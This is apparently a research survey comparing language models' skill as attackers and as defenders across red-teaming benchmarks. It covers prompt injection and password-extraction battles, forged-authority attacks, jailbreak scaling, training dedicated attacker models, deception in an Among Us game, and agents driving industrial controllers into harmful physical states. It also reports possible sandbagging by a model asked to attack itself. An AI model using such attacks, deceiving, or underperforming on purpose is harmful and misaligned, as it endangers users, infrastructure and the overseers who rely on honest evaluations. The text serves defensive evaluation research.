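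These refusals are enough to hide the link between attack and defence. Replacing the later GPT-5.6 runs in the table with the earlier ones lowers the correlation from 0.64 to about 0.26, and adding Fable 5 lowers it to 0.09. Pairing the later attack scores with the earlier BOTS scores still gives 0.59, so the lower BOTS scores in the later runs don't explain the difference. The first set of attack scores mostly reflected which models were willing to attack, and a researcher who took them at face value would have concluded that attack skill barely predicts defence skill.

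## Three models tested as manipulators and as targets: the Security Arena matrix

Repairing flaws and finding intruders are both active defence. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested the other kind of defence, resistance to manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns trying to manipulate one another, and themselves, on a benchmark called Security Arena. Opus was the best attacker and, narrowly, the best defender. Gemini came second in attack and last in defence, while GPT-5.4 came last in attack and second in defence. The two skills appear to have a weak positive link in these results, but small changes in the rules would make it weakly negative.

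### Fifteen tries against a defender with no memory

Security Arena has 21 scenarios. In each, the defending model does an ordinary office task, such as reviewing code, answering support tickets or listing the action items from a meeting. The attacker controls one piece of the material, such as a supplier's invoice or a customer's ticket, and tries to cause a specific bad outcome. In 11 scenarios the attacker plants misleading text there, and in six it tries to extract private data. The other four concern unsafe output, an unapproved software package and the defender's confidential instructions.

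A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends early if the attacker succeeds. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's answer and the scoring program's feedback, then tries again. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Lambda, the cloud-computing company behind the benchmark, says in *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* that this imbalance is deliberate, because a real attacker can keep trying while the agent forgets earlier attempts. The defenders only write answers, so agreeing to unlock a door has no real effect.

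Each of the nine pairings fought five battles per scenario, 945 in all. Attackers won 108 of them, but only three in the first round, and wins were still accumulating at the 15-round limit. Attackers also needed feedback from their earlier attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, they won 13 of 36 battles when they could see those attempts and none of 36 when they couldn't, with the same number of tries.

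Giving the defender a memory helped it as well. With Opus attacking, the attack success rate across three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. Almost all of the improvement came from the meeting scenario, where the attacker's wins dropped from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Testing a defender without memory may therefore overstate how often one with memory would fail. A single-message test of resistance to manipulation would have missed nearly every failure in the matrix.

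### Every win is someone's loss

The table gives the share of battles the attacker won, with the number of wins out of 105 in brackets.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% (15) | 15.2% (16) | 21.0% (22) | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% (3) | 6.7% (7) | 6.7% (7) | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% (7) | 6.7% (7) | 22.9% (24) | 12.1% |
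| **Average as defender (lower is better)** | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The average attack success rate is 11.4% whether we average over attackers or over defenders, because each attacker's win is also a defender's loss. We can therefore learn only from how the models rank in each role, not from comparing the two averages.

The models rank Opus, Gemini, GPT-5.4 in attack and Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini in defence. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. With only three models, a correlation at least this high would occur half the time even if the two skills were unrelated.

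Even the defenders' order is uncertain. Opus lost 25 of its 315 battles as defender and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference that chance would easily produce (p = 0.57). GPT-5.4 would have lost fewer than Opus if Jain and colleagues had stopped every battle after three rounds (7 losses to 12) or after ten (21 to 23). Ranking GPT-5.4 first in defence would change the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 if the attackers' order stayed the same.

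The scoring rule matters as much. Jain and colleagues mostly counted an attack as successful when the bad outcome appeared in a particular part of the defender's answer. They also tried a broader rule that counts a protected word or number wherever it appears. Under that rule, Opus lost 48 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 34 and Gemini lost 70, so Opus again ranks below GPT-5.4 as a defender.

Nearly all of Opus's extra losses come from two scenarios about confidential information. In some of the added detections, a defender repeated something the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule against printing it but may reveal nothing new. Jain warned in *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a 2026 conference talk, that simple scoring often counts a safe refusal as a successful attack. The narrower scoring rule filters out refusals, but this can hide a real leak. Neither ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 is clearly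 right.

Gemini's rank above GPT-5.4 as an attacker is uncertain. Gemini won 38 battles, but 24 of them were against itself. Excluding battles in which a model faced itself, Gemini won 14 of 210 and GPT-5.4 won 10. When GPT-5.4 was the defender, the two attackers tied at seven wins each. If GPT-5.4 had come second in attack, the attack and defence rankings would have been the same.

If a model is easy to fool, its battles against itself raise both its attack rate and its loss rate. That alone can make good attackers look like poor defenders.

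GPT-5.4 may also have refused to carry out attacks it was capable of. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker's refusals limit what it can discover, and refusals had already distorted the Cybench scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

A firmer result is that Gemini resisted manipulation less well than the other two models. Attackers adapt during live battles, so each defender faced different messages, and some might have faced better attacks. Fixed-attack replay removes part of this difference. Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them three times against each model. Attacks that had originally succeeded against another model worked on Gemini in 29 of 72 trials, on GPT-5.4 in 11 of 150 and on Opus in 4 of 150. The three sets of attacks were not identical, but the gap is wide.

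The replays also indicate how noisy the results are. Messages replayed against the model they had originally fooled worked only 67% of the time. With five battles per scenario and pairing, much of the variation in the matrix must be due to luck.

### A lost password and a forged authority

Two scenarios are more informative about the models than the averages are. In one, the defender is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its working material, and the attacker tries to get the password. In the other, the defender decides whether to accept a conference paper based on the reviewers' scores, and the attacker tries to change those scores by claiming authority it doesn't have.

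Both scenarios had shown large differences in the first battles. Selecting the largest differences tends to exaggerate them, so Jain and colleagues ran 20 new battles per pairing. The table totals the new results for each model in both roles, and each number covers 60 battles.

| Model | Lost the password as defender | Obtained it as attacker | Accepted forged authority as defender | Got it accepted as attacker |
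|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 17 | 26 | 15 |

As a defender, Opus is more prone to giving up the password, and Gemini to accepting forged authority. The same pattern appeared in a further 60 battles per defender, with Opus as the only attacker. Opus gave up the password in 38 battles and never accepted the forged authority, while Gemini gave up the password in 12 and accepted the forged authority in 47. In one battle, Opus declined to share another user's password and then printed it while explaining a point about code.

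Across the rows, a model's attacks on a task indicate little about its own defence on that task. Opus and Gemini obtained the password equally often, but Gemini kept it in 57 battles and Opus in only 30. Opus forged authority well and never fell for it. Gemini forged it slightly better, but all 15 of its successes were against itself, and it failed in all 40 attempts on the other two models. GPT-5.4 was a poor attacker and a good defender on both tasks. These results show that a model may know how to perform a trick without being able to recognise it, but they can't show what is typical, because they cover only two scenarios, chosen for their contrasts.

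A single defence score hides all this because each scenario contributes only 1/21 of the average. A model that gave away the password in every battle and resisted everything else would have an overall attack success rate of 4.8%, better than any of the three. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios. If there had been ten password scenarios and one forgery, Gemini might have ranked as the safest model instead of the least safe. The password result is therefore more useful for choosing a model that will handle passwords, and the forged-authority result for choosing one that will take instructions from several people.

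### What the harness adds to each role

Gemini's vulnerability to forged authority was easy to fix. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main material over later additions that contradict it. With Opus as the attacker, Gemini accepted the forged authority in 13 of 15 battles without the paragraph and in none with it.

They tested the paragraph on six scenarios. Across all six, Gemini's losses as a defender fell from 64% to 30%, GPT-5.4's from 31% to 27% and Opus's from 27% to 21%, which narrowed the gap between Gemini and Opus from 38 points to 9. The password losses stayed at 18 of 45. In a small check on ordinary requests, the paragraph did not make the defenders less helpful, but 30 answers per condition were too few to detect a subtle effect.

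All three models in the matrix used the same harness, which is the right choice for comparing them. But the defence ranking applies only to that harness's instructions, and a buyer who writes better ones may find much smaller differences in defence between the models.

A public competition in March and April 2026 tested harnesses more directly. Teams submitted attacking and defending harnesses that all ran on one small open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* reports 22 teams and 574 submissions. The final harnesses fought 18,422 battles of up to ten rounds on the 21 scenarios.

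Depending on the harness, the same model lost between 5.7% and 32.2% of its battles as a defender, a range of 26.5 percentage points. The organisers' basic defender lost 29.6%. Most teams did better than that, and one did worse. Results for the attacking harnesses varied by a similar amount, 23.3 points. Changing the harness therefore affected both roles about equally, whereas in BountyBench it mattered much more for repairing flaws than for exploiting them.

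The three models in the matrix were only 9 points apart as defenders and 11 as attackers, but this doesn't prove that the harness matters more than the model. The best and worst of about twenty entries will usually be further apart than the best and worst of three, and a weak model leaves more room for a harness to help. Crashes also affect the comparison, because Jain and colleagues left out battles in which the defender's software failed. Two defenders had many of these, including the one with the lowest losses. Without those two, the range is 23.7 points, which is still more than twice either gap in the matrix.

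The harnesses teams added to protect the model affected how often it lost more than they affected which tricks worked best against it. Across the 21 scenarios, the losses of the basic defender (the plain model) and the average losses of the other defenders have a rank correlation of 0.95.

A defender can avoid manipulation by refusing every request, so the organisers also tested whether defenders answered ordinary questions helpfully. If a new submission failed this check, Lambda used the team's most recent submission that had passed. The median team passed 96.6% of the topics at the first attempt, and teams' losses were almost uncorrelated with their helpfulness (0.09). On the practice tasks used for this check, good defence did not come from refusing everything.

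Twenty teams entered both an attacker and a defender, a larger sample than in any comparison of models described so far. Jain and colleagues report each team's losses as a defender but not its wins as an attacker, so their paper doesn't show whether the same teams did well in both roles. Someone could calculate the correlation from the competition records, which identify both sides of each battle by pseudonym. But every team used the same model, so a high correlation would show that people who write good attacking harnesses also write good defending ones, not that a model with one skill has the other.

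### Seven models as challengers and judges

Automated red-teaming, in which models test other models, has more roles than attacker and defender. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a challenger that writes the tests, a target that answers them and a judge that decides whether each answer is a failure. Earlier results guide the choice of later tests. Failures include giving in to manipulation, but also inventing a fact, sounding too certain or refusing a harmless request.

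The comparison of roles covered every pairing of seven models as challenger and judge, 49 runs in all, with Kimi K2.6 always the target. The table shows the average share of tests that the judge marked as failures.

| Model | Failures found as challenger | Failures found as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% |
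| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.7% | 28.0% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.25, but this is not a correlation between attack and defence skill. Judging is a little like defence, since a monitor in a real system also has to recognise bad behaviour. But a judge may have a high figure because it notices more failures, because it raises more false alarms, or because its feedback happened to help the challenger.

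Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best challenger is not necessarily the best judge. They may well be right, but they checked the accuracy of only one judge, Kimi, so there is no ranking of judges by accuracy to compare with the ranking of challengers. In that check, six other models reviewed 282 of Kimi's verdicts and agreed with 98.9% of them.

The team also calculates that the choice of challenger accounts for 73.9% of the variation between runs, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and the pairing of the two for the remaining 20.5%. Most of the challenger's share is due to GPT-5.5, which was an exceptional challenger against Kimi. Without its seven runs as challenger, the shares are 40% for the challenger, 22% for the judge and 38% for the pairing. Each combination ran only once, so the pairing's share includes chance.

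The CART experiments closest to our question used the same seven models as targets, with Claude always the challenger and Gemini the judge. Gemini was among the models that failed most often in all three sets of tests, and it was the weakest challenger. DeepSeek failed about as often but was the third-best challenger. Claude resisted best in two of the sets but ranked fifth as a challenger. Its results as a target came from Claude testing itself.

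GPT-5.5 was by far the best challenger. As a target, it had one of the lower failure rates on established tests of harmful requests, but it was more vulnerable when it could use tools. So there is no single ranking of targets to compare with the ranking of challengers. The strongest and weakest challengers fit a link between attacking and defending skill better than those in the middle.

### A good critic that won't attack

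When an attack on a model fails, an automated red team has to work out why and then write a better attack. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these jobs the target can do. The target, critic and attacker all ran on the same model, so any difference in their performance came from what each session had seen and been asked to do, not from the model's ability.

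The tests used simulated business software for telecoms, office workflows, customer records and programming. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the simulated system in the intended way. When separate sessions did both the criticism and the attacking, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. When the target explained to a separate attacker why it had resisted, the success rate rose to 63.2%. When the target also had to write the next attack, the rate fell to 46.2%.

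The target seems to be the better critic because it still had the instructions, tool results and reasoning that had led it to resist, while an outside critic saw only a record of them. Hiding that reasoning from the target lowered the success of the attacks that followed by 6 to 17 points. An attacker gains from access to its opponent, as GPT-5.5 did in *GPT-Red* when it could query the defending model beforehand.

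Refusals explain part of the fall when the target became the attacker, since the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. GPT-5.1's refusals depended heavily on the harness. In OpenClaw, it refused almost no tasks when the attacker was separate and 84% when it had to attack itself. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, it refused only 3.6% of tasks when attacking itself, but its success with direct requests still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with "sandbagging", where a model does worse than it could without openly refusing, but they don't claim that it did so on purpose. It may just write poor attacks when the conversation is full of reasons not to attack.

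A second test, on GPT-5.5, confirmed only the top-ranked arrangement, self-criticism with a separate attacker, which was best in all four settings. In three of the four, the target that attacked itself did better than the fully separate arrangement, the reverse of the main result, although Kang and colleagues say the full order carried over. They don't report the number of tasks or repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 5.9-point gain from self-criticism is noise. Their category results for direct attacks on office workflows also appear to repeat those for telecoms.

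The 17-point drop is the more useful result for anyone measuring red-team capability, because the same model, with the same diagnosis of why the last attack failed, looked like a much weaker attacker when it worked from inside the defender's session. The study did not test whether the knowledge that helped the attacker could also help the target defend itself. Testing that would take only one more set of runs, with the target's own criticism added to its instructions before the next attack.

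## The case for a link: general ability raises both scores

Three or seven models are too few to reveal a general pattern, especially when they are about equally strong. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Across more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target, more capable models were better attackers and harder targets. This is the strongest evidence that skill in the two roles is linked, although the only defence it covers is resistance to manipulation.

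### Twenty-two attackers and twenty-nine targets

The 22 attackers came from five families of open models. The researchers first "unlocked" them by training away their refusals with about 1,500 harmful examples, so that no model would score badly just because it declined to attack. The 29 targets kept their safety training. Commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic served only as targets.

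Each attacker tried to make each target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attackers used four published methods in which one model writes persuasive messages to another, with tactics such as role-play, emotional appeals and slowly escalating conversations. An attack succeeded if any of up to 25 tries produced a harmful answer, and the researchers kept each pairing's best result across the methods. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

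An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Panfilov and colleagues report the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Despite the six hundred pairings, this correlation is based on only 22 models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.95. The interval should be somewhat wider, because models from the same family resemble each other.

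The researchers measured each target by the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. This rate fell as the target's exam score rose, and a curve based on the exam score explained 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91.

These results compare each role with general ability, not with the other role. If ability were the only link between the roles, the correlation between attack skill and resistance would be the product of their correlations with ability, 0.88 × 0.91, or about 0.8. That estimate is rough and generous, because the 83% leaves out four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains this extra resistance. The Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on attacks.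 Later Llama models fit the trend again.

The finding about targets is also harder to interpret because newer models tend to be more capable and their makers have improved their safeguards. Either change could make the models harder to manipulate. The finding about attackers is firmer because the researchers could hold the target fixed and change only the attacker.

No single system played both roles either. The attacking copy of a model had lost its refusals, so it would have been a terrible defender. The link is between how well a model can attack with its refusals removed and how well the ordinary version resists attacks.

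### What the gap between two models predicts

Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a curve that predicts the attack success rate (ASR) from the gap in ability between attacker and target. They first convert each exam score p, written as a fraction, to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The gap δ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. The median curve across targets, leaving out the four that fit badly, is

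logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, it gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

The curve differs between model families. Llama 3 models were harder to break at a given gap, and more effective attack methods succeeded across larger gaps. But the curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models left out of the fit, which suggests the pattern isn't limited to a few open models.

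Attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam than with the science and engineering parts. All the correlations were high, since more capable models do better at nearly everything, so the difference is weak evidence. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers use psychological insight, as human con artists do, but acknowledge that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion. If they are right, the result may have little bearing on attackers who break into networks.

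More capable models were also better at judging whether an answer was harmful. A better judge only helped the attacker choose its best message when it could submit just one, and did not raise the success rate when all 25 tries counted.

### Why the link fades among equals

General ability is a common cause here. A model that reasons well can devise a better trick and can also see through one, even if neither skill has any direct effect on the other. Suppose that each score is the sum of two parts, general ability and a skill that matters only in that role, and that the parts are independent. If the role-specific skills vary equally, the correlation between attack and defence is

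variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of role-specific skill).

If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across a broad mix of models, and each role-specific skill has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between attack and defense scores is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. Among leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 5 points while the role-specific skills vary as much as before. The correlation would then be 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2.

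The range is restricted again, but this time the leading models differ in how well they defend, for reasons that their attack scores don't reflect. These differences aren't noise, so running each model more often would not restore the correlation.

The gap curve also cannot help a buyer choose between two models with equal exam scores, because it predicts the same 31% whichever one attacks. None of the attackers scored above about 62% on the exam, well below the leading models even then, so the study has no attack scores for the models a buyer would probably consider.

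Later comparisons fit this account reasonably well. Among the 15 models that worked as both hackers and log investigators, the correlation was 0.64 overall but 0.45 among the ten best hackers. In Security Arena, with three strong models, small rule changes could reverse the sign of the correlation.

### Do lying and lie detection improve together?

General ability would link skill at attack and defence only if it raised both. In the party game Among Us, impostors try to kill the crewmates without being found out, while the crewmates do chores and vote to eject anyone they suspect. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version, each with two impostors and five crewmates.

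They gave every model two Elo ratings, the system used in chess: a "deception" rating from its games as an impostor and a "detection" rating from its games as a crewmate. All ratings start at 1,500. An impostor rated Rᵢ, facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected win rate. A 100-point advantage means an expected win rate of 64%.

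In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's charts, deception ratings ranged from roughly 1,350 to 1,650, and detection ratings only from roughly 1,400 to 1,550. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did much better than the others as impostors, but small and older models were about as good as the reasoning models when playing crewmates. The researchers don't give a correlation between the two ratings, but it can't be very strong, because newer models had higher deception ratings but not higher detection ratings.

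Part of the difference may come from the rules. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so a single model's skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. That would narrow the spread of detection ratings even if models differed as much in detection as in deception. Crewmates can also win by finishing their chores, without detecting anyone. In a post on the project's first version, also titled *Among Us*, the researchers described being a good crewmate as a bit harder than being a good impostor. A reader of the post objected that models have read a lot about this game in training and know that impostors are supposed to lie, and suggested repeating the experiment with neutral role names.

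Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, found the opposite pattern, in which detection improved with model size but deception did not. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models and, instead of relying on wins, asked players during meetings whom they suspected. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with detection for crewmates (0.81) but only weakly with deception for impostors (0.22). Impostors' ratings were more closely related to how well they survived (0.47).

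If the same is true of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, their "deception" rating may mostly reflect other ways of winning, such as choosing victims who are alone. But the two versions of the game differ, and Mirakhor's impostors succeeded at deception too rarely to give much basis for ranking them on it.

Mirakhor also reports a correlation of −0.62 between a model's skill at detecting impostors and its survival as one. This is poor evidence that the skills are opposed, because all the players in each game ran on the same model. Such games distort the comparison, as in Security Arena. Here, a model that detects well makes its own impostors lose.

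So the two studies disagree about which skill grows with ability, and neither found that both do.

### Willing attackers that attack badly

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold if someone trained a weak model specifically to attack. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), using a method they call AdvGRPO. The attacking model writes several attacks for the same harmful request, and a judge scores the target's answers from 0 to 1. Each attack's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The attacker also earns separate rewards for staying on the request and following its assigned strategy.

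The table gives the success rates of attacks on GPT-4.1, measured on HarmBench, for single messages and for conversations of up to five turns. The untrained models' scores are the trained models' scores minus the gains that Bullwinkel and colleagues report.

| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to attack | 69.5% | 84.5% |
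| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to attack | 71.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | – | 11.5% |

Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attacked better than the 7-billion one, as we would expect from the scaling study. But after training, the smaller model scored higher, 84.5% to 60%. Someone who used these attack scores to infer general ability, and then inferred defensive skill from general ability, would choose the wrong model.

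The trained 14B attacker also succeeded in 82 to 88.5% of multi-turn attacks on three models it wasn't trained against. Panfilov and colleagues thought trained attackers often transfer poorly to new targets, but this one did better than that. All three targets were small models, so the result doesn't show that the attacks would transfer to a stronger one.

Removing a model's refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker. Given the same instructions, the 14B model did slightly worse without its refusals than the ordinary version did. This may be because a model willing to do anything can carry out the harmful request itself instead of writing a message that persuades the target to do it. Attackers in training made this mistake so often that Bullwinkel and colleagues gave such messages no reward. GPT-4o scored only 11.5%, although it is generally a stronger model than either Qwen2.5 model.

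A model may get a low attack score because it is unwilling to attack or because it lacks the skill, and the score alone doesn't show which. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, began near zero because it often recognised the task as an attack and censored itself. Training took about ten steps to overcome this first. The Qwen2.5 models were already fairly willing to attack and mainly lacked skill.

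Panfilov and colleagues also removed their attackers' refusals, but the more capable ones still attacked well. The harness may explain much of the difference, because these attackers followed detailed published methods and had up to 25 tries. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their unlocked GPT-4o one of those methods, Crescendo, its success rate rose from 11.5% to 35.5%.

### Does training one side help the other?

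Bullwinkel and colleagues next trained an attacker and a defender together, alternating between them every few steps. The defender, Qwen2.5-7B, earned rewards for resisting attacks and for answering harmless questions. The table's first four columns show the share of attacks that succeeded on four standard tests, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

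| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

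Training against the larger attacker produced the more resistant defender, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders. The improvement is clearest on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. On the other two tests, it is smaller than the variation they found between repeated training runs. The more resistant defender also left 11.2% of the harmless requests unanswered, compared with 4.4% for the one trained against the smaller attacker.

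When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender then had little to learn from. Starting with an attacker that had some training fixed this, and the resulting defenders were safer on average.

None of this shows that skill carries over from one role to the other within a single model, because AdvGRPO and AdvGame train two separate models. Self-RedTeam, an earlier method, trains one model to play both roles. That model became more resistant on all four tests, though much less so than the separate defenders. But it had practised defending as well as attacking, so its gains can't be attributed to the attacking.

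The evidence lacks an experiment that trains a model only to attack and then tests how well it resists. Such a model might well resist worse, since Qwen3.5-9B's training began by teaching it to go along with harmful aims.

### A defender forty times larger

If general ability improves defence, replacing a small defending model with a much larger one should help. *ACEA* makes this comparison for its two message filters, the three-stage classifier and the single yes-or-no question, using a large Mistral model and one about forty times smaller. The same attacker tried to get secrets out of chatbots protected by each version.

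| Filter | Model behind it | GPT-4o chatbot | Ministral 3B chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | Large | 0% | 0% |
| Three-stage | Small | 0% | 0% |
| Single question | Large | 4.4% | 63.3% |
| Single question | Small | 13.3% | 70.0% |

On the weaker chatbot, Ministral 3B, changing the filter's design cut the attacker's success rate from about two-thirds to zero. The model's size made a difference of only two attacks in 30, which could easily be chance. The larger model did somewhat better on the GPT-4o chatbot, where the attacker won 4 of 90 rounds instead of 12. But those 12 wins were split 6, 0 and 6 across three runs, so another set of runs could show no difference.

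The researchers conclude that the model's size matters only when the filter's design is weak. Their results can't establish this, because the attacker won at most one round in 30 against the three-stage filter, whichever model the filter used. That left the larger model almost no room to do better. Part of that filter also works without a language model, by matching suspicious phrases and hiding confidential data in the replies. Every message in these runs was an attack, so a filter that blocked everything would have looked perfect.

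Many of the zeros in the experiment may not be due to a filter. In one run of 30 rounds, the single-question filter blocked no messages but still got a perfect defence rate because the chatbot refused every attack itself. A fairer test of size would use the weaker chatbot, an attacker good enough to get past the three-stage filter some of the time, and ordinary messages that the filter should let through.

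## Tests of models as attackers of industrial equipment

The targets in the earlier tests could lose data, money or secrets. A power plant or waterworks also has pumps, breakers and turbines that can break or hurt someone. The computers and controllers that run such equipment are called operational technology (OT).

The most common of these is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that repeats a short cycle, often several times a second. It reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to valves, motors or heaters. The process responds, which changes the sensor readings. Operators and engineers connect over a network to read the controller's values and change its settings.

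Electrical substations switch power lines and change their voltage. In a digital substation, protective relays and other devices exchange messages under an international standard called IEC 61850. One of its message types, GOOSE, has no built-in security, according to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (Moore, 2026), so an intruder may be able to forge messages or replay old ones.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) explains that office security mostly protects confidential data, whereas operational technology (OT) puts availability and physical safety first. Disconnecting an infected laptop is good practice in an office, but disconnecting a controller may cut off the water supply. An attacker who breaks in may also fail to cause physical damage, because a controller may overwrite the attacker's change on its next cycle, or its protective logic may shut the process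 down before any harm occurs. Capturing a flag on a plant's network is therefore weak evidence that the attacker could damage the plant.

### From a reachable controller to an overfull tank

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that can already reach a controller can cause a lasting physical effect. It connects real PLCs from four manufacturers to four simulated processes: a water tank, a heater, a heated mixing vessel and a set of four linked tanks.

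Each agent received the controller's address, a description of the process, a few process readings, and a harmful goal such as overfilling the tank. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. It had up to an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. The scoring program used records of the network, the controller and the process, so an agent could not earn credit by claiming success.

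Five models tried each of the 16 combinations of controller and process three times. They succeeded in 75 of 240 sessions, or 31%.

| Model | Successes (of 48) | Rate, with 95% interval | Combinations with at least one success | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 79% (67–92) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 31% (17–46) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 19% (4–38) | 4 | 2 |
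| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 17% (4–31) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 10% (0–23) | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 accounts for half the successes. The other four models' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which may have lowered some scores, as refusals did for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench.

Most failures happened at one of two points. In 98 sessions the agent never got a valid reading from the controller, nearly always on the same two PLCs, whose protocols are harder to set up. Agents that could read the controller almost always changed a value that affected the process (137 of 142 sessions), but in 62 of those 137 sessions they failed to hold the process in the harmful state. The linked tanks were the hardest, because the goal required one tank to be very full while another stayed within a narrow range.

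These obstacles seem to test different skills. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a simulated controller that used one common protocol, agents got past the first obstacle in all 60 sessions but succeeded in only half of them. Giving agents more readings from the process did not change whether they could read the controller, but it raised successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched sessions.

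GPT-5.5 was ahead on both. It reached the goal in 38 of the 40 sessions in which it changed a relevant value, while the other models together reached it in 37 of 97 such sessions.

The 31% is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. The agents started with access that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. The processes were simplified simulations, each with a single controller, and no operator was there to notice the rising water and intervene.

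### Eighty-one tasks in a digital substation

Keppler and colleagues wrote 81 tasks to test whether models' hacking skills carry over from ordinary computers to substations. Thirty involve reading the configuration files that describe a substation, and another 30 involve analysing recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, the agent works on a live, simulated device and may have to operate a breaker or alter a protective setting.

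Five models attempted the tasks both with ordinary typed commands and with CritLayer, a set of tools that handles the industrial protocols for them. The table shows the share of traffic and live tasks they solved.

| Model | Traffic, ordinary commands | Traffic, special tools | Live, ordinary commands | Live, special tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.0% | 86.7% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
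| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.0% | 86.7% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.7% | 83.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
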